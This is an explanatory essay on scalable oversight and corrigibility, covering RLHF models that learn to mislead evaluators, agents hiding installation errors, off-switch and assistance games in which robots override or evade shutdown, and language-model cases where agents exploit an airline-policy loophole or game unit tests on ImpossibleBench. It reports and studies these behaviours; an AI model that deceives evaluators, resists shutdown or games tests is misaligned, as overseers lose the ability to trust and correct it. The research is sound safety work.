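The argument shows what training rewards, but not how often real models learn to exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They found that RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

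*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and argues that bugs may explain much of this result. In the story task, the reward model, which stood in for human judgement during training, never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the opening, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to sound right, but it can't raise its score by being right more often. In the paper's rerun of the original setup, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

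They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or on one of the smaller details they had changed.

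The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the settings and did not repeat the human study. They found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they did not retrain a model to measure the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of the limited evaluator, since Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator who can't see everything. It does less to defend the limited agent, because the agent in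 the CUDA example could follow a better honest policy than the one it learns, while the model in the story task usually had no way to find the right answer. The experiment shows that a model will learn to persuade when it can't learn to be correct, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Recovering the goal from a log

If the learner goes wrong by assuming the evaluator saw everything, it can try using the evaluator's beliefs, b(h | o), instead. Lang and colleagues ask how much it could then learn from unlimited feedback if it knew those beliefs exactly.

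In a second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, worth 5. The attempt also succeeds half the time. A failed attempt lowers the total by 1 and shows up in the log. A successful installation doesn't show up unless the agent asks for detailed output, which lowers the total by 1 because the evaluator finds it annoying. When the log mentions only Python, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is there too, and so estimates the value at 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 6 = 1.5. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which is worth 3 on average, but the evaluator's estimates average only 0.75. Standard training chooses the detailed output, for which the actual and estimated averages are both 2.5.

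A learner that knows about the 10% has to work out how much of the 1.5 comes from each explanation. It can do this because the total is a sum of rewards for separate states, and other logs are unambiguous:

- installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth 0
- failing without installing Python first is worth −1
- doing nothing is worth 0

Python therefore adds 1, so installing it and stopping is worth 1. The quiet success must then be worth (1.5 − 0.9 · 1)/0.1 = 6. The learner recovers this value, although the evaluator never assigned it to any outcome she could identify, and installs NumPy quietly.

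The learner can still fail in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two histories are equally likely, and each is really worth 11. She would make the same choices if the ordinary success were worth 1 and the one with suppressed errors were worth 21, because the average is still 11. A learner that settled on those numbers would calculate a value of 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for logging them, so it would hide them despite having a perfect model of her beliefs.

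Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the evaluator's feedback leaves undetermined about the return function. It consists of all the changes to that function that could come from some reward on states and that, under the evaluator's beliefs, average to zero for every observation. If the only such change is zero, her feedback determines the value of every history up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the agent should do. Otherwise, more feedback of the same kind can't help, but a log of whether the agent had suppressed error messages would.

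Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while the learner that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth version, the learner still hid errors.

No real learner would know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumed 20% instead of 10% would value a quiet success at 1 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.5. Quiet installation would then seem to be worth 1.75, less than the 2.5 for detailed output, and the learner would make the same mistake as standard training. The less likely the evaluator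 thinks an explanation is, the more precisely the learner has to know her belief to recover the explanation's value.

### From whole histories to features

People reading a long computer log form an impression of a few things they care about, such as whether the program works, rather than beliefs about every state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes behaviour by its features, as inverse reward design does. Let λ(h) be the list of features that the behaviour h really has, and let ε(o) be the list that the evaluator believes it has after observing o. If w contains a weight for each feature, the true value is wᵀλ(h) and the value the evaluator perceives is wᵀε(o).

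One of their examples is code with a security vulnerability. Suppose a program gains 4 points for working and loses 10 for having a vulnerability. The table uses invented numbers to show how an evaluator might see three programs.

| Program | Real features | Features she believes in | True value | Value she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Works, obvious vulnerability | works, vulnerable | works, vulnerable | −6 | −6 |
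| Works, subtle vulnerability | works, vulnerable | works | −6 | 4 |

A learner that treated the evaluator's ratings as accurate would assign 4 to the subtly vulnerable program. A learner with information about what she had noticed would infer that she values a working program at 4 and a vulnerability at −10. It would correctly value the program at −6, even if she kept approving programs like it.

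If she had never noticed a vulnerability in anything, its weight would always be multiplied by zero, as the weight for lava was when Alice wrote her reward. Any cost for vulnerabilities would then fit her feedback. In general, the ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here E turns weights into the value she would perceive in each observation, and Λ turns them into the true value of each history. V is the set of weights the learner considers possible, and ker E contains the weights for which the perceived value is zero in every observation. The formula therefore gives the differences in true value that would never show up in her feedback. The earlier result about state sequences is the special case in which the features are visits to particular states.

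A belief model is *complete* when this ambiguity is zero. If V puts no restriction on the weights, the model is complete exactly when the learner can build every history's real feature list by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists the evaluator believes are right. The evaluator doesn't have to be right about any particular history. In the table, she is wrong about the subtly vulnerable program, but its real features match the ones she sees in the obviously vulnerable one.

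Narrowing V can also make the model complete. Suppose the learner treats obvious and subtle vulnerabilities as two features. The evaluator never perceives the subtle kind, so the learner can't infer its weight from her feedback, and the model is incomplete. If the learner assumes that both kinds have the same weight, the model becomes complete. The assumption is sensible if the evaluator cares about being hacked, but the learner can't confirm it from her feedback.

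### A model that covers the evaluator's

So far the learner has needed to know which features the evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a condition they call covering. The learner uses its own model, which may have many more features than the evaluator's model. The learner's model covers the evaluator's if a single linear map turns any weights she might have into weights in the learner's model that preserve both the true value of every history and the perceived value of every observation.

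Their main theorem about covering states that if the learner's model covers the evaluator's and is also complete, any weights in it that fit all her choices give the right value for every history, up to a constant. The proof is short. Because of covering, the translation of her real weights fits her choices and gives the right values. Because of completeness, any other weights that fit her choices equally well must give the same values. (The last part of the printed theorem names the perceived return as the result, where the proof derives the true one.)

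For example, a learner could add program length to its features. The evaluator doesn't care about length, so her weights stay the same, with a zero added for length. If the learner sees her treat a long program and a short one alike, it can infer the zero without being told.

There is a tradeoff between covering and completeness. Adding features makes it more likely that the model can express whatever the evaluator cares about, but she may never perceive the added features. The model with two kinds of vulnerability covers hers, since both kinds can have a weight of −10, but it is incomplete unless the learner ties the two weights together.

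Under covering, the learner doesn't need to know which features matter to the evaluator, but it still has to be right about what she believes when she sees o. If it assumed that she had spotted the subtle vulnerability, it would treat her approval as evidence that vulnerabilities don't matter to her. Only her rating of −6 for the obviously vulnerable program would conflict with that conclusion, and a learner could attribute the conflict to noise.

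### Features from a foundation model

Nobody could write out such a model by hand for the tasks AI systems now do. Lang and Forré propose building it from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. A foundation model internally represents the text or images it processes as long lists of numbers, which may contain most of the concepts people use to judge behaviour.

According to the theorem, the system would need two models. One would process everything the agent did, and its internal representation would serve as λ(h). The other would process only what the evaluator saw and would have to match her beliefs, so that its representation could serve as ε(o). The learner would fit weights that predict her choices from the second representation, then apply those weights to the first. In the robot hand example, it would learn what people like from a representation of "a hand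 grasping a ball", then apply that to a representation of "an empty hand in front of a ball".

A reward of this kind depends on how the foundation model represents the behaviour rather than how the behaviour looks to the evaluator, so the agent gains nothing by standing in front of the camera. But an agent trained hard enough might find behaviour that misleads the foundation model.

The proposal depends on three assumptions that the theorem does not establish. A person's concepts must correspond to linear combinations of the numbers in the representation. The second model must reproduce people's mistakes, which is harder to check than whether its answers are correct, because researchers would need records of what evaluators believed as well as what they chose. The evaluator must also perceive enough for the model to be complete, which is least likely for the concepts she understands worst.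 Lang and Forré's work is theoretical and doesn't settle whether any of these assumptions holds. An experiment could test them by hiding part of the agent's behaviour from evaluators, training on their choices, and comparing the inferred values with the choices of people who saw all of it.

A simpler proposal, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), adjusts the standard formula for comparisons to account for what annotators know and how well they can judge. If the adjustment only gave less weight to an unsure annotator's choices, it would reduce the damage from the evaluator's mistaken approval of the robot hand, but it would not turn that approval into evidence that she wanted the ball grasped.

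### Showing people more

OpenAI's researchers solved the problem with the robot hand without modelling anyone's beliefs. They added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth and see that the hand was empty. When a few lines in a picture can correct the evaluators' belief, this is clearly the better method, because the learner can then take their feedback at face value.

Judging what an AI system did gets harder as these systems do work that people can't easily check. *Amplified oversight*, also called scalable oversight, tries to keep evaluators well informed by giving them AI assistance. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe its aim as amplifying people's ability to oversee increasingly powerful systems. But this assistance may work less well than early results suggested. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods seemed to succeed,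 and finds that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Lang and Forré's approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to correct the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. It could draw correct conclusions from feedback that people have already given, or from people who have no time to study an explanation. But the learner has to know what those people believed, and the NumPy example shows that it may tolerate little error about this. Giving evaluators better information also makes their beliefs easier to predict, because they have seen what happened and don't have to guess.

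A belief model can also indicate which information is worth giving evaluators. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything, with many cheap ones. The ambiguity shows which cases need the expensive kind. In the CUDA example, evaluators need to see whether the agent suppressed errors in installations that *succeeded*, where most people wouldn't think to look. In the code example, someone could point out the vulnerability in a few programs and ask the evaluator to rate them again. She would still miss the other vulnerabilities, but her new ratings would show how much they matter to her.

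## Orders that the agent thinks are mistaken

Unlike an evaluator, who judges what an agent has already done, a supervisor can stop or redirect the agent as it works. If the agent knows more about the environment than the supervisor, some orders will look wrong to it. Such an order may rest on the supervisor's false belief, but the agent may also be wrong about the environment, the goal or the supervisor's beliefs. In that case, the order may be the last chance to prevent a mistake.

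### A game with one shared reward

Researchers usually study this problem with assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard version, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward. The game consists of

⟨S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, dynamics and discount factor as before, except that the next state now depends on both players' actions. The human chooses actions from A_H and the robot from A_R. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on θ, a member of Θ that describes what the human wants. P₀ is the starting distribution over states and θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human knows θ.

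Sharing a reward with the robot gives the human a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, and a robot that took this as her preference would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own two items are worth only 0.02 less, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

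Her lesson depends on her knowing what the robot can make. The game has only one T, which the human uses to choose her action and the robot uses to interpret it. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.9 and a staple at 0.1, but wrongly believes the robot can make at most 50 of either. She sees no reason to give up the staples, so she makes one of each. A robot that assumes she knows it can make 90 paperclips infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. If the robot knew what she believed, it would realise that her choice was almost no evidence of her preferences and that it should ask.

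To cover such cases, the game must include the human's believed dynamics, B, alongside T. The robot has to infer B as well as θ, and B can change during the game. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses this kind of structure. Its assistant models the environment's dynamics separately from changes in the human's cognitive state, which the assistant's actions can affect.

Adding B requires much more computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a standard game reduces to a single-agent problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, because θ is the only private information. With 100 states and 10 possible goals, that is 1,000 hidden states. If the human might also be wrong about any of ten facts, B has 1,024 possible versions and the problem has more than a million hidden states. The usual solution, a pair of policies that is best for both players together, also no longer describes what will happen,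 because the human is planning for a different game.

A large number of possible goals may not rule this out on its own. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working alone, a simulated human completed 70.8% of a house in 200 actions. With the assistant's help, it completed 79.8% in 158 actions. When the assistant built a wall too high and a person broke one of the surplus blocks, the assistant removed the others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds efficient algorithms for a repeated version of assistance games.

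Laidlaw and colleagues still needed an accurate model of how people act, and got the best results by combining imitation of people with search. An imitation model could learn the effects of a common false belief without representing the belief. It would then predict the mistaken actions, but the assistant couldn't use it to work out what to explain.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the state. This allows for ignorance, but not for every kind of false belief. They show that the human can form well-calibrated beliefs about the state if she knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy, but someone who has the switches backwards doesn't know the rules.

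### When waiting is worth more than acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question of deference to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

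Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both cases possible.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she judges wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

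0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

so the robot should wait while e is below 0.4.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A robot that overestimates e will override sound orders. If the human errs 10% of the time but the robot puts the figure at 50%, it acts at once and loses 3 on average. The same threshold applies if the robot asks first and then decides whether to obey. After an order to stop, a robot with the correct 10% figure would estimate only a 14% chance that the action was good. With the 50% figure, it would estimate a 60% chance and go ahead. Underestimating e leads to a smaller loss here. If the human errs half the time but the robot puts the figure at 10%, it waits for her and loses only 1.

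Sometimes the human really is a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, and the second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

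A false belief can reduce the first term to zero. Suppose the agent proposes to drive through Alice's ford, with the same odds as before. Alice thinks the water is too deep, so she refuses whether or not the crossing would go well. Her refusal therefore carries no information about U. Waiting is worth 0, and acting is worth 2.

But the robot may be wrong about why she refuses. She might know that the ford is shallow and also know something the robot doesn't, such as whether the far bank has collapsed. If q is the probability that she can tell a good crossing from a bad one, waiting is worth 6q, so the robot should wait if q is above one third. Before acting against her refusal, it therefore needs good evidence that Alice has a false belief and must also be fairly sure that this belief is her only reason for refusing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that a robot that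 knows exactly what the human wants can still choose disastrously if it lacks a fact that she has.

### A robot with the wrong model of its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction in which a human orders an action in every round. The robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far and decides whether to follow the latest one. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns over always obeying.

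If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better unless the human always gives the best order. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying people who make more mistakes, but that gain takes longer to appear because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

The researchers then gave the robot wrong models. In their simulations, each round offered ten actions described by numerical features, and the human's preferences were weights on those features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features she cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a car whose model includes speed and fuel but not comfort may treat an order to take the smoother road as an error. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the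 right model, and still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

They also proved that misjudging how noisy the human is doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the preferences that make her orders most probable. A wrong noise level stretches or shrinks all of that robot's estimates by the same factor. The theoretically best robot also gives weight to its initial beliefs, so if it thinks she is noisier than she is, it relies too much on those beliefs and too little on her orders.

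Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action after seeing only that order. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing, and equally well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

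The safeguard offers little protection against false beliefs. It detects orders that no preference in the robot's model can explain, but a false belief often produces orders that the wrong preference fully explains. A robot that knows the wiring can explain an order to press the left switch by supposing that the designer wants the alarm. The order would pass the check, and the robot could then override later orders in pursuit of the wrong goal. The simulated humans in these experiments made random mistakes but had no false beliefs about what the actions did.

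Some evidence suggests that modelling the right kind of human error is useful even if the model is rough. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a simulated person who is still learning which options are best. In almost every case, the person did worse with a robot that ignored this learning than with no help. Robots that accounted for learning generally did better, even when they assumed the wrong learning rule, though some still failed to help.

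### A fault that orders cannot reach

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that these results protect people least when they most need an off switch. The proof that a robot benefits from following informative orders assumes that the robot has a correct model, but people need an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

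In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at 54 when θ = 1. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. Even if it treats an order to stop as perfect evidence about θ, it has no reason to obey. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, so it loses 50. This lowers the expected total by 2.5, which is more than the remaining cases can add.

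A robot that is certain its designer has the switches backwards can attribute every objection to the designer's confusion, so no objection can reveal that the robot itself is mistaken.

Carey also shows how a faulty world model can defeat the safeguard that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the robot fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it intends either. The human repeatedly orders the good action, and because the robot predicts each order perfectly, it concludes that its model is sound. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

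### Giving the robot more to be uncertain about

One reply is to widen the range of possibilities the robot considers. The results on extra features support this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also supports it by proving that a robot supervised by an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof assumes that the robot and the human know the same prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in real applications.

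However, more uncertainty about the human's error rate, e, does not always help. In the worked example, the value of waiting falls linearly as e rises, so in a single decision only the robot's average estimate of e matters. A robot that is sure e is 0.5 will act, and so will one whose estimate is spread evenly around 0.5, because the average is the same. If the first robot instead allows a 20% chance that e is only 0.05, its average falls to 0.41 and it still acts. At 30%, the average is 0.365 and it waits.

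Uncertainty about the goal also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that making it defer more than the evidence warrants loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. Carey objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take too much computation, and that any shortcut could bring the problem back.

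Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead change how the robot interprets human actions. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go equally well at the side or on top for the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 75% sure she wants the second. If she places a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is acting as she would if building alone raises its probability for the first shape only from 25% to 40%, so it completes the second. Placing the block on top would strengthen the robot's mistaken belief. If such a robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the second shape, she can't correct it in time.

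A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal does better. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of assistance games, a robot that interprets actions this way identifies the goal in one step. They suggest that this also makes robots more responsive to people, even when the robot's model of the human is inaccurate. But this responsiveness helps only if the robot knows what the person thought the action would do. A designer who had the switches backwards would clearly signal that she wanted the alarm when she did not.

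### Obedience as a fixed rule

Another reply is to make the robot obey some orders regardless of what it infers. Suppose the programmers in Carey's game hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and, if the robot does something else, order it to shut down. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

The rule fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command applies. A faulty robot that expects a shutdown order will take a route on which nobody can give one. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent between the two, but then even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so. Carey concludes that designers should put the shutdown function in a small, separately verified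 module, and give the robot a slight incentive to keep it.

A fixed rule also has to specify when it applies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the desired response to shutdown requests relative to particular circumstances, because the right response may vary. It also drops an earlier requirement that the agent should never cause such a request, because encouraging a request may be the right choice for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

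When a designer has false beliefs, the most useful limit on obedience is probably to require the robot to obey orders to stop but not orders to act. Obeying "Press the left switch" sets off the alarm, whereas the worst result of obeying "Stop" is a closed door. The robot can therefore propose pressing the right switch, as the translation policy recommends, and still let the designer refuse. In the worked example, a robot that always accepts a refusal gives up 1 on average when the human errs half the time, and gains 3 when she errs 10% of the time. Stopping can still cause harm, as when a car stops on a motorway.

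In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) list conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. The agent must know what the human has observed, and the human must not request shutdown when it isn't needed. A human with a false belief can violate the second condition even if the agent has observed everything the human has.

### Telling the human before acting

The robot can also try to improve the human's order by explaining the action to her first. In the worked example, suppose she would misjudge the action half the time, and an explanation would lower this to 10% but reduce the payoff by 0.5. Explaining and then waiting is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, compared with 2 for acting and 1 for waiting without explaining. The robot therefore does better by explaining and respecting her decision than by overriding her.

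*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines when communication makes deference worthwhile. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

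| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits without saying which code it has, the human should allow the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. So the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human because neither of them has all the facts. If it can tell her which code it has, she can choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2.

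Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it observes can always defer without losing value. But when it can communicate only part of what it observes, giving it one extra message can, in some games, change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These results assume that both players know the rules of the game, and the researchers leave differing priors to future work. Suppose the human wrongly believes that legacy code crashes version 1.0. Even after the assistant tells her it has legacy code, she refuses to run it there, and the average falls to 5/4, less than if the assistant had run legacy code without asking. The assistant therefore has to correct her belief about what the code does, as well as tell her what it observed.

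More detail can leave someone who makes mistakes worse off. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a short summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she expects it to be worth 4. From the full manual, she also learns the better setting's exact value. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she is careless when she knows that little is at stake. The assistant therefore has a reason to withhold the manual, even though they both want the same thing.

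The same researchers also find a reason for an assistant to reveal its errors. In a variant of the CUDA example, the assistant can turn on error logging before it attempts the installation. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. With logging, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average value is 0.5. Without logging, her best choice is not to run it. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, whereas standard training on human feedback could reward hiding errors.

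### Influence in both directions

An assistant that can improve a person's orders by informing them can also change those orders by misleading them. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) call this influential inseparability. They argue that agents affect people's trust and expectations whether or not designers plan for it, so the agent should model these effects explicitly. In their framework, the state includes the person's unobserved mental state, and the reward has one component for the task and another for the person's satisfaction. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to rebuild a user's trust.

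The evidence so far is preliminary. Students drove a robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This supports the claim that a robot's behaviour shapes what people think of it, but the study didn't test whether an agent could use that influence safely.

Adding satisfaction to the reward also changes the robot's incentives. In an ordinary assistance game, the robot gains nothing by getting permission for a harmful action, because the harm lowers its own reward too. A robot rewarded for satisfaction as well may gain from a person's false belief. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends on expectations, and that an agent might aim to exceed low ones. Suppose satisfaction is the value of the result minus the value the person expected. A delivery worth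 5 to someone who expected 5 adds no satisfaction, but if the robot first persuades her to expect 2, the same delivery earns it 3 for satisfaction.

They suggest safeguards such as limiting how quickly an agent may change someone's trust and penalising it for reducing their autonomy. The first would also slow honest corrections. If Alice sees the robot standing safely in the ford, she may rightly change her mind at once. A better safeguard would restrict the robot to true statements that she can check herself and leave her satisfaction out of its reward.

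## Language models given instructions that rest on a false assumption

A robot in an assistance game starts with an explicit set of goals that the person might have, whereas a language model usually starts with text that someone wrote based on their beliefs about the situation. The model may discover partway through a task that those beliefs are wrong.

### An airline policy with a gap in it

τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. In its airline section, the agent receives a written policy that forbids changes to basic economy flights. In one scenario, a distressed customer asks to move such a booking by two days, and the agent passes if it refuses.

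Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, solved the problem another way, by upgrading the customer to a cabin that allows flight changes and then changing the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the policy line the model relied on, which lets passengers on any ticket, including basic economy, change cabin if they keep the same flights. Each step obeyed the policy, but the benchmark scored the result as a failure.

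The customer wanted to fly two days later and had no reason to care how. The people who wrote the policy wanted to stop changes to the cheapest tickets. The test's writers wanted to see whether an agent would keep to the policy under pressure, and they assumed that keeping to it meant refusing. Their mistake about what a sequence of permitted actions could achieve was a false belief about dynamics, like the designer's belief about the two switches.

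The agent can't tell what the airline wants just from knowing about this mistake. The airline might want to forbid all changes to cheap tickets, or it might want passengers to pay for flexibility if they need it. An author who believed the rule had no workaround could write the same sentence in either case, just as Alice could write the same reward whether or not she minded lava.

| What the agent does | Obeys the wording | No changes on cheap tickets | Flexibility only for those who pay | New dates for the customer |
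|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Upgrades, then changes the flights | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Upgrades, changes the flights, then downgrades | yes | no | no | yes |

The last row assumes that the airline refunds the fare difference after the downgrade. The model's system card, a technical report on its tests, describes this variant and another in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one.

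Anthropic judges the behaviour differently in its two accounts. In the announcement, it calls the upgrade legitimate and presents it as creative problem solving, though it adds that similar cleverness could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. In the system card, it describes the model as exploiting loopholes against the policy's apparent intent. That description clearly fits the third row. The second row is harder to judge, and the scoring rubric can't settle it, because the people who wrote it hadn't thought of the upgrade either.

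The behaviour disappeared when the policy stated the airline's intention, which was to prevent *any* route to a change. Anthropic attributes the original behaviour to empathy for the customers, so the model may have given their wishes too much weight as well as misjudging the airline's.

The testers' mistake also affected the scores. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed other errors in the tasks too, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. It was also correcting a test of its own models.

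### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers check code with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the answer it should give. Someone who asks an agent to make the tests pass normally believes that the tests agree with the written specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made that belief false.

ImpossibleBench uses a language model to alter the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses larger software projects. In the one-off version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require 5 where the specification implies 4. In the conflicting version, the wrong test is added beside the correct one, so no program can pass both without cheating. The SWE-bench set excludes any altered task that the original solution or an unchanged program could still pass.

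The main instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the ideal pass rate was zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The two benchmarks also used different agent software, so project size may not explain the whole difference.

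The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the loosest instructions, which asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both passed the tests more than 85% of the time. An agent can't do both on these tasks, and it may be unclear which matters more. But the rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests, so the models were trying to pass them without being explicitly asked to. The strictest instructions reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

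On SWE-bench, the strict instructions helped less. Replacing them with looser ones raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end a task at once by flagging it for a human was much more effective for the OpenAI models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The agents had otherwise received up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure, and the feedback also raised the average rate slightly. Some models may have kept working towards a pass because the software offered no other clear way to finish. But that can't excuse the passes under the strict instructions, which identified the source to trust, so the agents didn't have to infer anything about the programmer's beliefs.

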